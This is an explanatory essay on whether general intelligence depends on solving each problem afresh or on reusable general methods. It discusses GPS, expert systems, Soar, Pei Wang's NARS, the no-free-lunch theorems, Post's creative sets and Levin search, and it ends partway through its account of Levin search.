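# Does general intelligence need a new solution for each problem, or general methods it can reuse?

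## What the question is and how its terms are used

Artificial intelligence can be narrow or general. A narrow system does one kind of work, such as playing chess or filtering spam. A general intelligence copes with a very wide range of problems, including some that nobody prepared it for. Humans are the usual example. Researchers disagree about how a general intelligence does this. Some think a narrow system applies methods it already has, while a general intelligence must work out a new way of solving each problem it meets. Others think being general means having methods, or methods for making methods, that work across many problems.

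"Problem", "method" and "new" each have several meanings, and the answer depends on which meanings are used, so the two sides can easily misunderstand each other.

### Types, instances and occurrences

When computer scientists speak of "the sorting problem", they usually mean finding a procedure that puts any list in order. Quicksort, for example, takes one item, puts everything smaller before it and everything larger after it, and then does the same to each of the two parts. Someone who only needs to sort the numbers 3, 2, 4, 1 has a different task, and its solution is the list 1, 2, 3, 4. In *Case-by-Case Problem Solving* (2008), Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, calls sorting in general a problem type and sorting a particular list a problem instance. He also uses a finer unit, the occurrence, which is one encounter with an instance at a given moment, with the knowledge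 and resources the solver has then. A teacher who alphabetises the same thirty exam papers twice, once at leisure and once in a hurry, meets one instance in two occurrences and may well go about it differently each time.

In conventional computing, a person solves a type of problem by designing an algorithm, a fixed procedure of well-defined steps, and the machine applies it to instances. But as Wang points out, people rarely face whole types of problem in ordinary life. They sort the papers in front of them, and nobody asks them for a routine that would sort all possible papers. So a solver can deal with some instances of a type without having solved the type, by using features specific to those instances.

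The claim that each problem needs its own solution therefore means different things depending on whether a "problem" is a type, an instance or an occurrence. It is at least plausible for types, since quicksort can't play chess. It is often plainly false for instances, because quicksort can sort any list. It is a strong and unusual claim for occurrences, since it implies that a system may treat the same list differently the second time it meets it. Wang defends a similar claim, called "case-by-case problem solving", for systems that have no usable algorithm.

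### Object level and meta level

An object-level method, such as quicksort or long division, solves problems of a given type directly. A meta-level method is a procedure for finding, building or choosing object-level methods. Examples include looking through a programming manual for a routine that suits long lists, or writing a first version, testing it and repairing whatever fails. The label depends on what the problem is. A program that searches for sorting programs is an object-level method if the task is to find a sorting program, but a meta-level method if the task is to sort a list.

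Much of the dispute arises because people describe the machine's behavior at different levels. Some argue that since a computer only ever follows algorithms, it cannot solve a problem for which it has none. Wang replies that a machine with no algorithm for a problem can still follow algorithms for other jobs, such as handling input, drawing single inferences and dividing up computing time. The steps that lead to the solution are determined as these algorithms run. An observer could correctly say either that the machine worked out a new method for the problem or that it used the same general method as always.

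Torres Montoya (2018), in *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence*, compares two imaginary systems. One recognises which environment it is in and retrieves the best solution from a complete store. The other has no stored solutions, so it generates candidates and compares their performance. The system with the store performs better, yet Torres Montoya counts only the searching system as intelligent, and describes general intelligence as the algorithm that discovers and builds narrow, efficient solutions. This is a choice of definition rather than a finding. The paper also mentions a rival definition, in which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many environments. By that measure, the system with the store is more intelligent.

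### What "new" can mean

A "new solution" for each problem could mean just a new answer, which a familiar method can easily produce. Anyone who multiplies two thirty-digit numbers by hand almost certainly writes down a product that nobody has written before, using a procedure from primary school.

More often people mean that the procedure is new to the solver, who combines steps in a way she has not tried before. Whether anyone else has tried it is a separate question, which matters a great deal when discussing discoveries.

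A stronger claim is that nobody can repeat the procedure. Wang has this in mind when he writes that the sequence of steps in a case-by-case solution "is not repeatable". An observer can record the steps afterwards, but they depended on the state of the solver's memory at the time, and the next meeting with the same problem will probably run differently. (A recording of the steps that sorted 3, 2, 4, 1 would still sort that list if someone replayed it. What does not recur is the process that arrived at them.)

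Finally, the procedure may be of no use afterwards, even if it could be repeated. For example, movers might work out the sequence of tilts and turns that gets one sofa down the stairs of a building due for demolition next week.

A one-off solution is a procedure that someone puts together for one problem instead of using a method they already have, whether or not it later proves useful again. Suppose a man drops his keys through a grating in the pavement and knows no method for getting them back. After some thought, he ties a fridge magnet to a length of string, lowers it through the bars and pulls the keys up by their steel ring. He already knew that magnets hold steel and that string can reach where his arm can't, so only the combination was new. A month later, a screw rolls behind his washing machine, and he immediately uses the same combination to get it back.

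Psychologists use the word transfer for the effect that solving one problem has on solving another. Going from the keys to the screw is near transfer, because the problems are alike. It would be far transfer if, years later, the man remembered the grating while working out how to separate steel cans from aluminium ones at a recycling plant. Transfer is negative when the earlier solution hinders the later one. For example, if the man next dropped a gold ring, he might fish for it with the magnet for a quarter of an hour before thinking of chewing gum on a stick.

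### The General Problem Solver

The argument about general methods is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver, or GPS. Their earlier program, the Logic Theorist, could prove theorems, but all its methods and knowledge were specific to logic (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992, *In Pursuit of Mind*). They wanted GPS to model human behaviour across many domains. They had college students solve logic problems while thinking aloud, and designed GPS to follow the same steps.

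In *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) say that a problem exists whenever someone wants an outcome and does not immediately know how to get it. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that narrows the search without guaranteeing the answer. They called their program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), general because it kept its heuristics separate from any subject matter. The core of GPS dealt only with objects, operators that turn one object into another, differences between objects, and goals. It contained nothing about logic or trigonometry. To apply it to a subject, a programmer added a separate part that defined that subject's objects, operators and differences.

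The main heuristic in the core of GPS was means-ends analysis. GPS found a difference between the current situation and the goal, then picked an operator that reduces differences of that kind. If something prevented it from applying the operator, it treated the obstacle as a new problem. Newell and colleagues illustrate this with a parent who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, and a car changes distance. The car won't run without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but nobody there knows that he needs one, so he telephones. Each obstacle becomes a smaller problem of the same form, so the same few steps apply to it. GPS also worked on the hardest differences first, even when this created easier ones.

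In logic, GPS had to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". It swapped the two halves, replaced the "if" clause with "P or Q", and swapped P and Q. With other definitions, the same core could prove the identity (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, working through 33 goals and subgoals. GPS also had a planning heuristic, which was to leave out some of the details, solve the simpler problem, and use its solution as a guide to the full one. In the example that Newell and colleagues print, the first plan fails when the details are restored, and GPS succeeds with the next.

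### Why weak methods disappointed

Researchers came to call techniques like means-ends analysis "weak methods". These methods use little knowledge of the task, so they apply to almost any problem but give little guidance in solving it.

One weakness of GPS was that a programmer had to set up each problem before the search began. Laird and Rosenbloom regard this setup as a key part of solving a problem. Somebody planning a journey, for example, must see that location, tickets and money matter and that most other things don't. GPS could reuse its search method, but a person had to supply everything else, including the choice of what mattered, for each subject.

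In the recordings of people at work, particular facts often guided the next move, and comparing the present state with the goal could not account for all such choices either. In the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, for example, where each letter stands for a digit, a solver who knows that D is 5 can see that T must be 0, because the last column adds D to D. Newell and Simon therefore began to write knowledge as separate if-then rules, each with its own conditions. They also noticed that parts of GPS would keep going deeper into one subproblem regardless of the larger task.

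General methods also required too much search. The number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of a solution, and a general heuristic removes too few of them. People practised in trigonometry know to reduce everything to sines and cosines. GPS did roughly that in its proof, but clumsily, without having the rule. Newell and colleagues anticipated this problem in 1959. They expected that, beyond a certain point, most of GPS's heuristics would serve to discover special heuristics for particular subjects. That would move the general method to the meta level and leave the object-level work to specialised methods.

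A group at Stanford concentrated on specialised knowledge. Its program DENDRAL inferred the structure of molecules from data in analytical chemistry. In *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971), Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg separated generality, the breadth of problems a system will take on, from expertness, the quality of its answers and the resources needed to produce them. They observed that "the experts usually are specialists" and, in the same paper, first published the lesson that "knowledge is power". DENDRAL became the forerunner of expert systems, programs that work from a large store of specialist knowledge about one field. Buchanan and Feigenbaum adopted the if-then rules they used for DENDRAL's chemistry after hearing Newell lecture on the format in 1967.

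The specialists still sought generality, but in other places. DENDRAL's builders hoped to reach it by automating the acquisition of specialist knowledge, according to Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*. *On Generality and Problem Solving* ends with a design based on the "big switch" theory, in which a general system is a collection of special ones plus a mechanism that selects among them. Lenat, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, held that a program needs a great deal of knowledge to do a complex task well, and that in unexpected situations it must also fall back on more general knowledge and draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. *The Nature of Heuristics* traces some new heuristics to older, more general rules that a program had adapted to the data it was working with.

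Newell returned to general methods in the 1980s with Soar, a system he built with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. In Soar, knowledge of the task was supposed to shape one universal weak method into whatever the task required, with no step for selecting a method. As a test, the three rebuilt part of R1, an expert system that configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Their version began with general knowledge that took a lot of computation to use. Soar automatically compiled this knowledge into fast, shallow rules, so a general method was producing narrow ones and keeping them.

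Researchers who study human learning have drawn similarly mixed lessons from the history of GPS. Romero and Kalmpourtzis (2025), in *Metacognition and self-regulated learning in manipulative robotic problem-solving task*, conclude that researchers should study problem solving within specific tasks, because methods become less effective as they become more general. They still accept that people bring planning, monitoring and evaluating skills to any task. Their own case study follows one adult with four robot cubes, so they rely on earlier research for both points.

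### Three positions

Three broad positions remain. The first is that one general method solves problems across subjects, with subject knowledge serving only as its input. The usual candidate is general-purpose search, a process that takes any goal from a wide class and returns a plan for achieving it. The second is that many narrow methods solve problems together, with something to choose among them. The third is that the solver assembles a separate approach for each problem, using whatever knowledge and time it has at that moment.

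## The case for solving each problem afresh

Pei Wang defends the third of these positions and has built a system that works this way. He contrasts it with what he calls algorithmic problem solving, the conventional approach in which a person designs an algorithm for a type of problem and the computer applies it to instances. The computer's answer depends only on the algorithm and the input, so if it sorts the same list again next week, it will go through the same steps.

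This only works if the system has an algorithm it can use, and Wang gives four reasons why it may not. For some types of problem, mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can exist. For others, an algorithm may exist but nobody has found it, or people may know one that the system doesn't. Or the system may know an algorithm but lack the time or memory to run it. For example, a program could in principle play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, but this would take far too long.

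When a system has no algorithm for a problem, Wang would rather have it solve the particular instance directly, because that instance is usually all it faces. According to him, most AI research instead has the system look for an algorithm first and then apply it. Someone fitting six suitcases into the boot of a car doesn't need a method for packing any set of boxes into any space, which is a notoriously hard problem. She can put the big one in first and squash two soft bags into the corner.

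What she knows and how much time she has also change from one occasion to the next. In August she packs the same six cases in a different order because she is late, or because she remembers that the soft bags got wet in July.

Much of this argument depends on a definition. Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, proposes defining intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system that has a suitable algorithm and the resources to run it has enough of both. Wang (2011), in *Behavioral Self-Programming by Reasoning*, concludes that a system needs intelligence only when it lacks a suitable algorithm or the resources to run one. This makes it nearly true by definition that intelligent problem solving does without a ready-made algorithm. Wang defends the definition partly by appealing to ordinary usage, since most people don't call a sorting program intelligent.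 But many people would count a bookkeeper's mastery of her procedures as part of her intelligence. If they are right, the argument covers only some of what an intelligent system does.

The argument also depends on Wang's claim, in *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving*, that people rarely solve problems by following a predetermined algorithm. Wang says nobody needs to run psychological experiments to know this. The claim is plausible for getting keys out of a grating, but less so for long division or for a pilot working through a checklist.

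### How NARS works

Wang's system is the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS. It runs on an ordinary computer and stores what it knows as statements in a formal language. Some of these are "beliefs", which summarise its experience. Others are "goals", statements that it tries to make true. It also accepts questions. (These are technical terms, and nothing here depends on whether a program can really believe anything.)

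Every belief in NARS can be revised, which is why Wang calls the system non-axiomatic. Each belief has two numbers, frequency and confidence. Frequency is the share of the evidence so far that supports the statement. Confidence is the current amount of evidence divided by the amount there will be after one more observation. If a statement has held in three trials out of four, its frequency is 0.75 and its confidence is 4/5, or 0.80. If it has held in thirty trials out of forty, its frequency is still 0.75, but its confidence is 40/41, or about 0.98. Confidence can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches it, so new evidence can always change the system's estimate.

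NARS derives new beliefs from old ones with a fixed set of inference rules. If pressing a switch turns on a lamp, and the lamp lights the room, deduction gives the belief that pressing the switch lights the room. Induction turns an observation of one event following another into a tentative general rule, and abduction proposes an explanation for something observed. Both are weaker than deduction, so Wang caps the confidence of their conclusions at 0.5. Another rule pools the evidence when NARS reaches the same statement from different sources. NARS also reasons backwards from goals. From the goal of a lit room and the belief about the switch, it derives the goal of pressing the switch. If it can press the switch by running a piece of code, it has found an action that serves the original goal.

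The system can't follow up every combination of goals and beliefs, so it gives each item a priority. A task with priority 0.8 gets about twice as many steps as one with priority 0.4. Priorities fade with time, and they rise for items that have proved useful or that bear on what has just come in. NARS also sorts its statements into "concepts" by the terms they contain, so that everything about doves, for instance, is in one place. It then repeats a cycle of five steps, which Wang describes roughly as follows:

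1. Move some waiting tasks into the concepts they belong to.
2. Pick a concept, then pick one task and one belief from it. Items with higher priority have a better chance.
3. Apply the inference rules to that task and that belief, which may produce new tasks.
4. Put the new tasks in the queue. If one of them gives the best answer so far to a user's question, or shows that a goal has come true, report it.
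5. Put the concept, task and belief back, with their priorities adjusted in light of the result.

Suppose a household robot runs NARS and has the goal of lighting the kitchen. It has learned that either pressing the switch or raising the blind usually brings light. On Monday it has just dealt with the bedroom blind, which has raised the priority of what it knows about blinds, so it probably considers the blind first and raises it. On Tuesday it has been changing light bulbs, so it presses the switch. The system forms its solution as it runs, without a programmed routine for lighting kitchens, and the solution depends on what else it has recently been doing.

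The answer NARS gives also depends on how busy it is. It spends only a few steps on a question and gives a shallow answer when many urgent tasks are waiting, but goes deeper when it has little else to do. It reports the best answer it has, then keeps working on the question at a lower priority and reports again if it finds a better one.

### Why Wang excludes other AI methods

Many other AI systems handle problems that no programmer has solved in advance, but Wang argues that they are still algorithmic. Case-based reasoning, despite its name, is one example. It finds stored problems that resemble the new one and adapts their solutions. Wang says that its algorithm is spread across the stored cases and the mechanism that selects and combines them.

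He also argues that reinforcement learning and genetic programming automate the designer's work but still have two phases. Reinforcement learning finds by trial and error which actions bring reward, while genetic programming varies programs and keeps the better ones. Both look for a procedure that handles a whole class of problems, then apply it to the instances. NARS is supposed to merge the two phases by working on the instance without first finding a procedure for the class.

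Wang also considers systems built from if-then rules, like those Newell and Simon turned to after GPS. These systems clear their working memory after each problem and leave their rules unchanged, so they handle the same problem the same way each time. Anytime algorithms come closer to NARS. They produce a rough answer quickly and improve it until someone stops them, so they can give different answers to the same problem, but only because the time allowed differs. He says that if the time allowed counts as part of the input, the result is a fixed mapping again.

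These tests are hard to apply evenly. Many case-based systems store each newly solved case, which changes how they treat the next similar problem. A reinforcement learner that keeps learning while in use changes too. An argument in Wang's *Three Fundamental Misconceptions of Artificial Intelligence* seems to imply that such systems pass. Wang imagines a system with a learning algorithm that first gives a poor answer to a problem and, after training, a better one. He concludes that, because its answers change, the system has an algorithm for learning to solve the problem but no algorithm for the problem itself. By the same reasoning, a reinforcement learner has no algorithm for its problem as long as it keeps learning.

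The remaining difference may be one of aim. Designers usually want a reinforcement learner to settle on a good procedure, while NARS has no such endpoint because its goals and knowledge keep changing. By 2011, Wang was listing reinforcement learning and genetic programming alongside NARS as ways for a system to program its own behaviour. He distinguished them by their assumptions about the system and its surroundings.

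### Whether it is an algorithm after all

A critic can object that NARS is a computer program whose next step follows from its code, the contents of its memory and whatever comes in. If the memory contents, the incoming data and any random numbers the program uses all count as input, then NARS follows one algorithm from start to finish. The physicist Roger Penrose similarly argued that if a fixed meta-algorithm governs how a learning system's algorithm changes, the two together are a single algorithm.

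Wang accepts that NARS is computing on two of the three scales he considers. A single inference step is an ordinary computation that somebody has written the code for. The system's whole lifetime is also a computation, with everything it ever receives as the input and everything it ever produces as the output. But he denies that NARS is computing on the scale in between, where the input is one task and the output is the result for that task. An ordinary sorting program is computing on all three scales, because earlier lists don't affect how it sorts the present one.

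On the middle scale, a critic might say that NARS follows a different algorithm each time a problem occurs. Wang replies, as mentioned, that an observer can record such an "algorithm" only afterwards and that it does not recur. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson call such algorithms "one-time" in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*. If "algorithm" covers these cases, the word loses its main use, because someone who knows a system's algorithm for a problem can normally predict what the system will do when the problem returns.

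This is a good reply about the sequence of steps, but it is less effective against the version of the objection that counts memory as input. NARS's own code is the program that turns a memory and a task into an output and a new memory, and it exists before the task arrives. Wang answers that a lifetime of input isn't what anyone means by a "problem". Nobody has argued that a person who could live the same life twice from the same starting state would act differently the second time. When people say that humans solve problems without algorithms, they mean that humans respond differently as their experience and circumstances change, and NARS does that too.

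That seems fair, but it makes the disagreement largely about description. Wang turns anytime algorithms back into fixed mappings by adding the time allowed to the input, and the critic does the same to NARS by adding its memory to the input. Wang says the cases differ because NARS doesn't select from a set of existing algorithms. They do differ in practice, because a time limit is one number and can easily recur, whereas the whole memory of a system like NARS will hardly ever be the same twice.

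Unrepeatable behavior is also weak evidence that a system has found a new method. A search engine that takes account of a user's history may return different results for the same query on Monday and Tuesday without having developed a new way of searching. Similarly, the robot that raised the blind on Monday and pressed the switch on Tuesday was using two methods it already had. To tell whether NARS has done something new, one would have to check which steps it combined and whether it had combined them before.

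### What NARS keeps

Wang's system solves each problem afresh, but it uses the same inference rules, working cycle and way of dividing up time whether the subject is lamps or medicine. Together, these form a fixed, general method at the meta-level. Wang also gives the system a few built-in operations, mainly for managing its own activity, and lets users plug in others as tools.

NARS carries over much of its earlier work as well. Suppose it splits a question into two subquestions, and the answer to the first settles the original question. In Wang's design, NARS may keep working on the second even after it has dropped the original question, because the answer could help with something later. If the same question or a similar one comes up again, it usually finds the answer sooner. NARS can also join operations into a stable sequence and keep it as a skill. If it had got the keys out of the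 grating with a magnet on a string, it could store that combination and use it on the screw behind the washing machine. In the terms used earlier, Wang's case-by-case solutions are one-off solutions that allow transfer, and he designed NARS to encourage it. When its memory is full, however, NARS deletes the items with the lowest priority.

Solving each problem afresh makes NARS less reliable. It may solve one problem well and fail at a very similar one, or drop a question without answering it. Even its designer usually can't tell whether a better answer is still to come, which also matters for safety. Wang calls this a "weaker" way to solve problems than running an algorithm, and offers it as a supplement, worth having only where no algorithm is available. Wang (2013), in *Solving a Problem With or Without a Program*, concludes that a general system can solve a problem with or without a program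 made for it.

So Wang's argument supports the claim that a general intelligence must be able to make progress on a problem even when it lacks a good method or the resources to use one, and that it can do this by combining familiar steps in an order nobody has planned. The argument does not establish that the system must work out a new way of solving each problem. If it already has a good method and the resources to use it, Wang would have it use that method.

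### What NARS has been able to do

NARS shows that one can build such a system, but it is harder to say how well it works. In *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, Hammer (2022) compared a version of NARS called OpenNARS for Applications (ONA) with table-based Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation. Hammer, who developed ONA, ran each system ten times on each of four tasks, for 10,000 steps per run.

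In a simple version of Space Invaders, ONA hit an alien with 86% of its shots and the Q-learner with 85%. In Pong, ONA returned 80% of the balls and the Q-learner 61%. A robot that had to find food among walls collected about 90 pieces with either system. The gap in Pong came from the controls. One press started the bat moving, and it kept moving until the player pressed stop. Q-learning assumes that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the latest action, but here it also depended on an earlier press. The Q-learner never learned to use the stop button, while ONA did in all but three runs. When Hammer removed the button, the scores were 98% and 97%.

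These results show that a reasoning system of this kind can learn simple skills about as well as an established method, and sometimes better. However, that method was old. Neural networks had already been learning Atari games from the raw screen image for years, whereas both of Hammer's systems received ready-made symbols such as "ballLeft".

More importantly, the tests hardly address Wang's main claim. Each system practised one task thousands of times with the same goal, which is exactly when a fixed procedure is worth learning. To keep the comparison fair, Hammer also switched off the part of ONA that reasons with general knowledge. He expects the approach to do well when goals change or the system has to plan for an outcome it has never seen, but left demonstrating this to later work. A test of case-by-case solving would give the system many unfamiliar problems, once each, and count how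 many it solves.

Other work on NARS doesn't fill this gap. The applications that Wang lists in *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* include projects with Cisco and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, but these combined NARS with other techniques. One of the Cisco papers, *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021), describes its system as the first to apply NARS to a visual reasoning task in real time. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) introduced a set of reasoning problems for ONA, but the set includes only problems for which ONA already gives the expected answer, so it can't show how often ONA would be right. According to *DriftScript* (2026), NARS's formal language is so hard to read and write that few non-specialists use the system.

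The control mechanism may also not be good enough. *Non-Axiomatic Term Logic* (2022) describes the way NARS chooses its steps as "very naive", and says that NARS struggles to discard useless inferences and reach significant results in time. GPS had much the same difficulty. *Non-Axiomatic Term Logic* suggests training the choice of steps by reinforcement learning. The system would still assemble a path for each problem, but it would reuse a learned skill to do so.

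### Ryle and Chapman

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle came to a similar view of ordinary thinking in his essay *Improvisation* (1976). For Ryle, someone thinking about what she is up against has to adjust to a situation that occurs only once, using things she has already learned. She wouldn't be thinking about this situation if she only repeated what she had learned, and she would be guessing if she had learned nothing. For example, a child asks a teacher why one can't add fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms. The teacher knows fractions and knows the child, but she has never had to answer this question from this child just after a lesson on batting averages, so her answer is partly improvised, however experienced she is.

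Ryle's account fits NARS quite well, although it concerns what thinking is and leaves open how a mind or a machine does it. It also makes the choice between new solutions and reusable methods look less sharp, because on his view all thinking contains some of both, in varying proportions. The teacher's fortieth answer to the same question, for example, will take less improvising than her first.

David Chapman, a writer who trained in AI at MIT, goes further than Wang. In his essay *How to Think Real Good* (2013), he says that there is no general method for figuring things out. He instead offers heuristics from his own research experience, such as learning how people think in fields far from one's own. His view counts against a single method for solving every problem, including a fixed procedure at the meta level, but not against reusable methods, since anyone can use his heuristics repeatedly.

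Chapman's main reason is that formulating a problem well is often most of the work of solving it. Before applying any technique, a person has to decide what is relevant and how to describe it, and Chapman knows of no technique for that. GPS could not do this either. NARS is meant to be more open and can form new concepts as it runs, but in the Pong test Hammer, not NARS, decided that what mattered was whether the ball was to the left of the bat, to the right of it, or level with it.

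## What mathematics proves about general methods

Chapman concluded from his experience of research that there is no general method. Other writers have tried to settle the question with mathematics. Some theorems seem to rule out a method that works on every problem, while others describe a single procedure that solves any problem in a very wide class almost as fast as the best specialised method. Both groups of theorems are correct, so which of them apply to general intelligence depends on their assumptions.

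### No free lunch

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) studied problems in which a solver tries options one at a time and sees how good each one is. They proved that every search method does equally well on average across all possible problems of this kind.

An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box holds a 0 or a 1, and someone wants to find a 1 by opening as few boxes as possible. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. Whichever box she opens first, it holds a 1 in four of them, and she stops after one opening. In two more, the first box holds a 0 and the second a 1, so she needs two openings. In the last two, she opens all three boxes and either finds a 1 in the third or finds none. The average is (4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 3) / 8 = 1.75 openings, regardless of the order in which she opens the boxes.

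She can't improve on this by choosing each box based on what she has already seen. If box 1 holds a 0, four fillings remain. Box 2 holds a 1 in half of them, and so does box 3. Wolpert and Macready prove the general case by repeating this step for any number of options. Over all possible problems, whatever a solver has seen so far and wherever she looks next, she finds each possible value equally often. So a climber looking for the highest point does no better on average by always moving to the best neighbouring spot than by always moving to the worst.

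Now suppose that whoever fills the boxes always puts a 1 in box 3. A solver who opens box 3 first needs exactly one opening. Opening it second takes 1.5 openings on average, and opening it last takes 1.75. Starting with box 3 would be slower in the other four fillings, where box 3 holds a 0 and this order takes 2.5 openings on average, but the solver never meets those fillings.

The AI researcher François Chollet has cited the theorem to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses it against definitions of artificial general intelligence that claim true generality. Both objections are sound against the idea of a method that would be best on every conceivable problem.

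However, the theorem doesn't support the view that a general intelligence must find a new method for each problem. For Wolpert and Macready, a search method is any rule, random or not, that picks the next option based on what the solver has seen so far. A system that improvises each time still has to pick its next box somehow, so it will also average 1.75 openings unless it knows something about the boxes beforehand.

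The theorem also doesn't account for computing time, because it counts only how many different options a solver tries. And it doesn't cover methods that use the problem's internal structure, such as those that reject a whole group of options after examining a partial solution.

### What real problems have in common

Wolpert and Macready accept that the problems people face are not an even sample of all possible problems, but they argue that structure helps only a solver who knows what it is and uses a method that fits it. Suppose one of the three boxes always holds a 1, but nobody knows which, and each box is equally likely to be that one. Every order then takes about 1.42 openings on average to find a 1, so no order is better than another. Some structure is useless even to a solver who knows it. If exactly one box holds a 1, and each box is equally likely to be that one, every order takes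 two openings on average.

Someone who played many rounds with the same boxes would soon notice that box 3 always had what she was looking for, and would start opening it first. She would be using a meta-level method, which learns from experience which object-level method to use. The theorem applies to this method too, because a thousand rounds with three boxes amount to one problem with three thousand boxes. If every way of filling those boxes is equally likely, the early rounds give no information about the later ones. A meta-level method therefore also depends on lasting regularities in the world, although its user doesn't have to know in advance what they are.

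The usual reply is that we live in such a world. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) objects that in the real world "the future does bear a relation to the past". It also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who calls the theorem trivial and considers citing it to establish limits on AI "not a promising sign".

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this reply measurable in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They start from a version of the theorem about learning from examples, in which every learner gets half of the unseen examples right on average across all possible ways of labelling things "yes" or "no". They then use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data, to examine what a typical labelling looks like. A very short program can print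 a million alternating 0s and 1s, but printing the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly takes a program about as long as the list itself.

Very few of all possible datasets can be generated by a program much shorter than the data. Fewer than one string in a million has a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string itself. An average over all possible datasets is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, which nobody could learn to predict. Goldblum and colleagues prove that if labels are random, a classifier can do noticeably better than chance on them only if its own description is long compared with the number of labels, as it would be if it had memorised them.

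Real data, by contrast, compress well, and the same learning method can often exploit this in unrelated subjects. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and web page clicks, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the images. Such networks were designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are usually related, but the neighbouring pixels in these images had no particular connection. The networks still predicted well, and a preference for simple solutions was enough to explain most of their success.

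Language models also assign higher probability to simpler sequences. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from arithmetic formulas and measured the probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to each one. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for the sequence grew longer. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, whose weights were random, produced simple repeating patterns far more often than chance would.

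The two papers also differ on how well a solver can choose among ready-made methods. Wolpert and Macready consider someone who runs two search methods for a while and then continues with the one that has done better. Averaged over all possible pairs of methods, this works no better than continuing with the one that has done worse. But that average includes every possible method, however absurd. Goldblum and colleagues consider an engineer who tests a hundred million models on 20,000 examples and keeps the best. With more than 99% probability, the chosen model's error rate on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test. A "big switch" of the kind Feigenbaum and colleagues proposed could thus choose reliably from a very large collection of methods, provided that the collection contains a suitable one and that new cases come from the same source as the test examples.

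Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in debates about how to build learning systems. Their evidence undermines the claim that every problem needs a specially designed method, but it comes from datasets that people collected because they expected to find a pattern. It is therefore less informative about problems that nobody has managed to put into a table. Some researchers also distrust the general assumption that simple possibilities deserve more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, rejects it as a basis for defining universal intelligence.

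### Undecidability and creative sets

For some types of problem, no method eventually gets every instance right, even if the solver accepts a poor average. The logician Emil Post gave a version of this result that bears closely on whether solving problems always requires something new.

Post (1944), in *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems*, considered procedures that generate whole numbers one after another, possibly for ever. In modern terms, these are programs that print numbers, and one can put them all in a numbered list. If a program ever prints a given number, running it for long enough will show this, but if it runs for ever without printing that number, waiting will never settle the question.

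Suppose, then, that somebody has a method for certifying negative answers, such as "program 12 never prints 40", and that it never certifies anything false. Post's argument shows that it must miss some true ones:

1. Write a program that watches the method at work. Whenever the method certifies that program n never prints n, the new program prints n.
2. This program is itself somewhere on the list. Call its number v.
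3. If the method certified that program v never prints v, program v would print v. The method would then have certified something false, which it never does.
4. So the method never certifies this statement, and program v never prints v. The statement is true, and the method has missed it.

One can patch the method by adding the missed statement, but the patched method is also fixed, so the same steps produce another statement that it misses. Post called a set of numbers "creative" if a program can list its members and there is a computable way to find, for any method that lists only non-members, a non-member that it misses. He concluded that mathematical thinking "is, and must remain, essentially creative".

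Finding the statement a method misses is mechanical, as Post's definition requires, so this result does not prove that a general reasoner must keep going beyond its methods. A machine can write the program in step 1, look up its number, add the missed statement and start again. It can even treat the whole endless series of additions as one new method and find a statement that method misses.

Post calls the process creative because any mechanical way of continuing it can in turn be surpassed. That is true, but it would distinguish people from machines only if people could continue in some way that no program could, and the theorem provides no evidence that they can. Someone who "sees" that the missed statement is true is also relying on the original method never to certify a falsehood, which Post notes there is no general way to check. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*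 (2011) raises a further difficulty for claims that human thought escapes the limits on computation, as it finds no reason to believe that people can efficiently solve the hard search problems that defeat computers.

Undecidability also applies only to types of problem with infinitely many instances. Post points out that one can decide membership of any finite set by comparing a number with a list of the members. Similarly, any thousand particular questions about whether some program ever prints some number have correct answers, so a correct table of those answers exists. A program that looks up the table is an algorithm for those questions. Post adds in a footnote that whether anyone can discover the entries is a separate matter. Finding each entry might require a different clever argument.

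This fits Wang's advice to work on the particular problem when no algorithm solves every problem of its type. But a person meets only finitely many problems in a lifetime, so the undecidability theorem can't rule out an algorithm that would have solved them all.

### Levin's universal search

In 1973, Leonid Levin, a computer scientist now at Boston University, published an algorithm that supports the other side of the argument. It applies to any problem whose answers are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. Examples include colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, and finding a proof of a theorem in a formal logic.

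*Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the idea behind Levin search with two algorithms. If nobody knows which is faster on a given problem, a computer can run both in parallel and stop as soon as one finishes. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search does the same with all possible programs. There are infinitely many, so it gives them unequal shares of the time. A program of l bits gets a fraction 1/2^l, and each extra bit halves its share. Most programs produce rubbish or nothing, so the search has to check every output.

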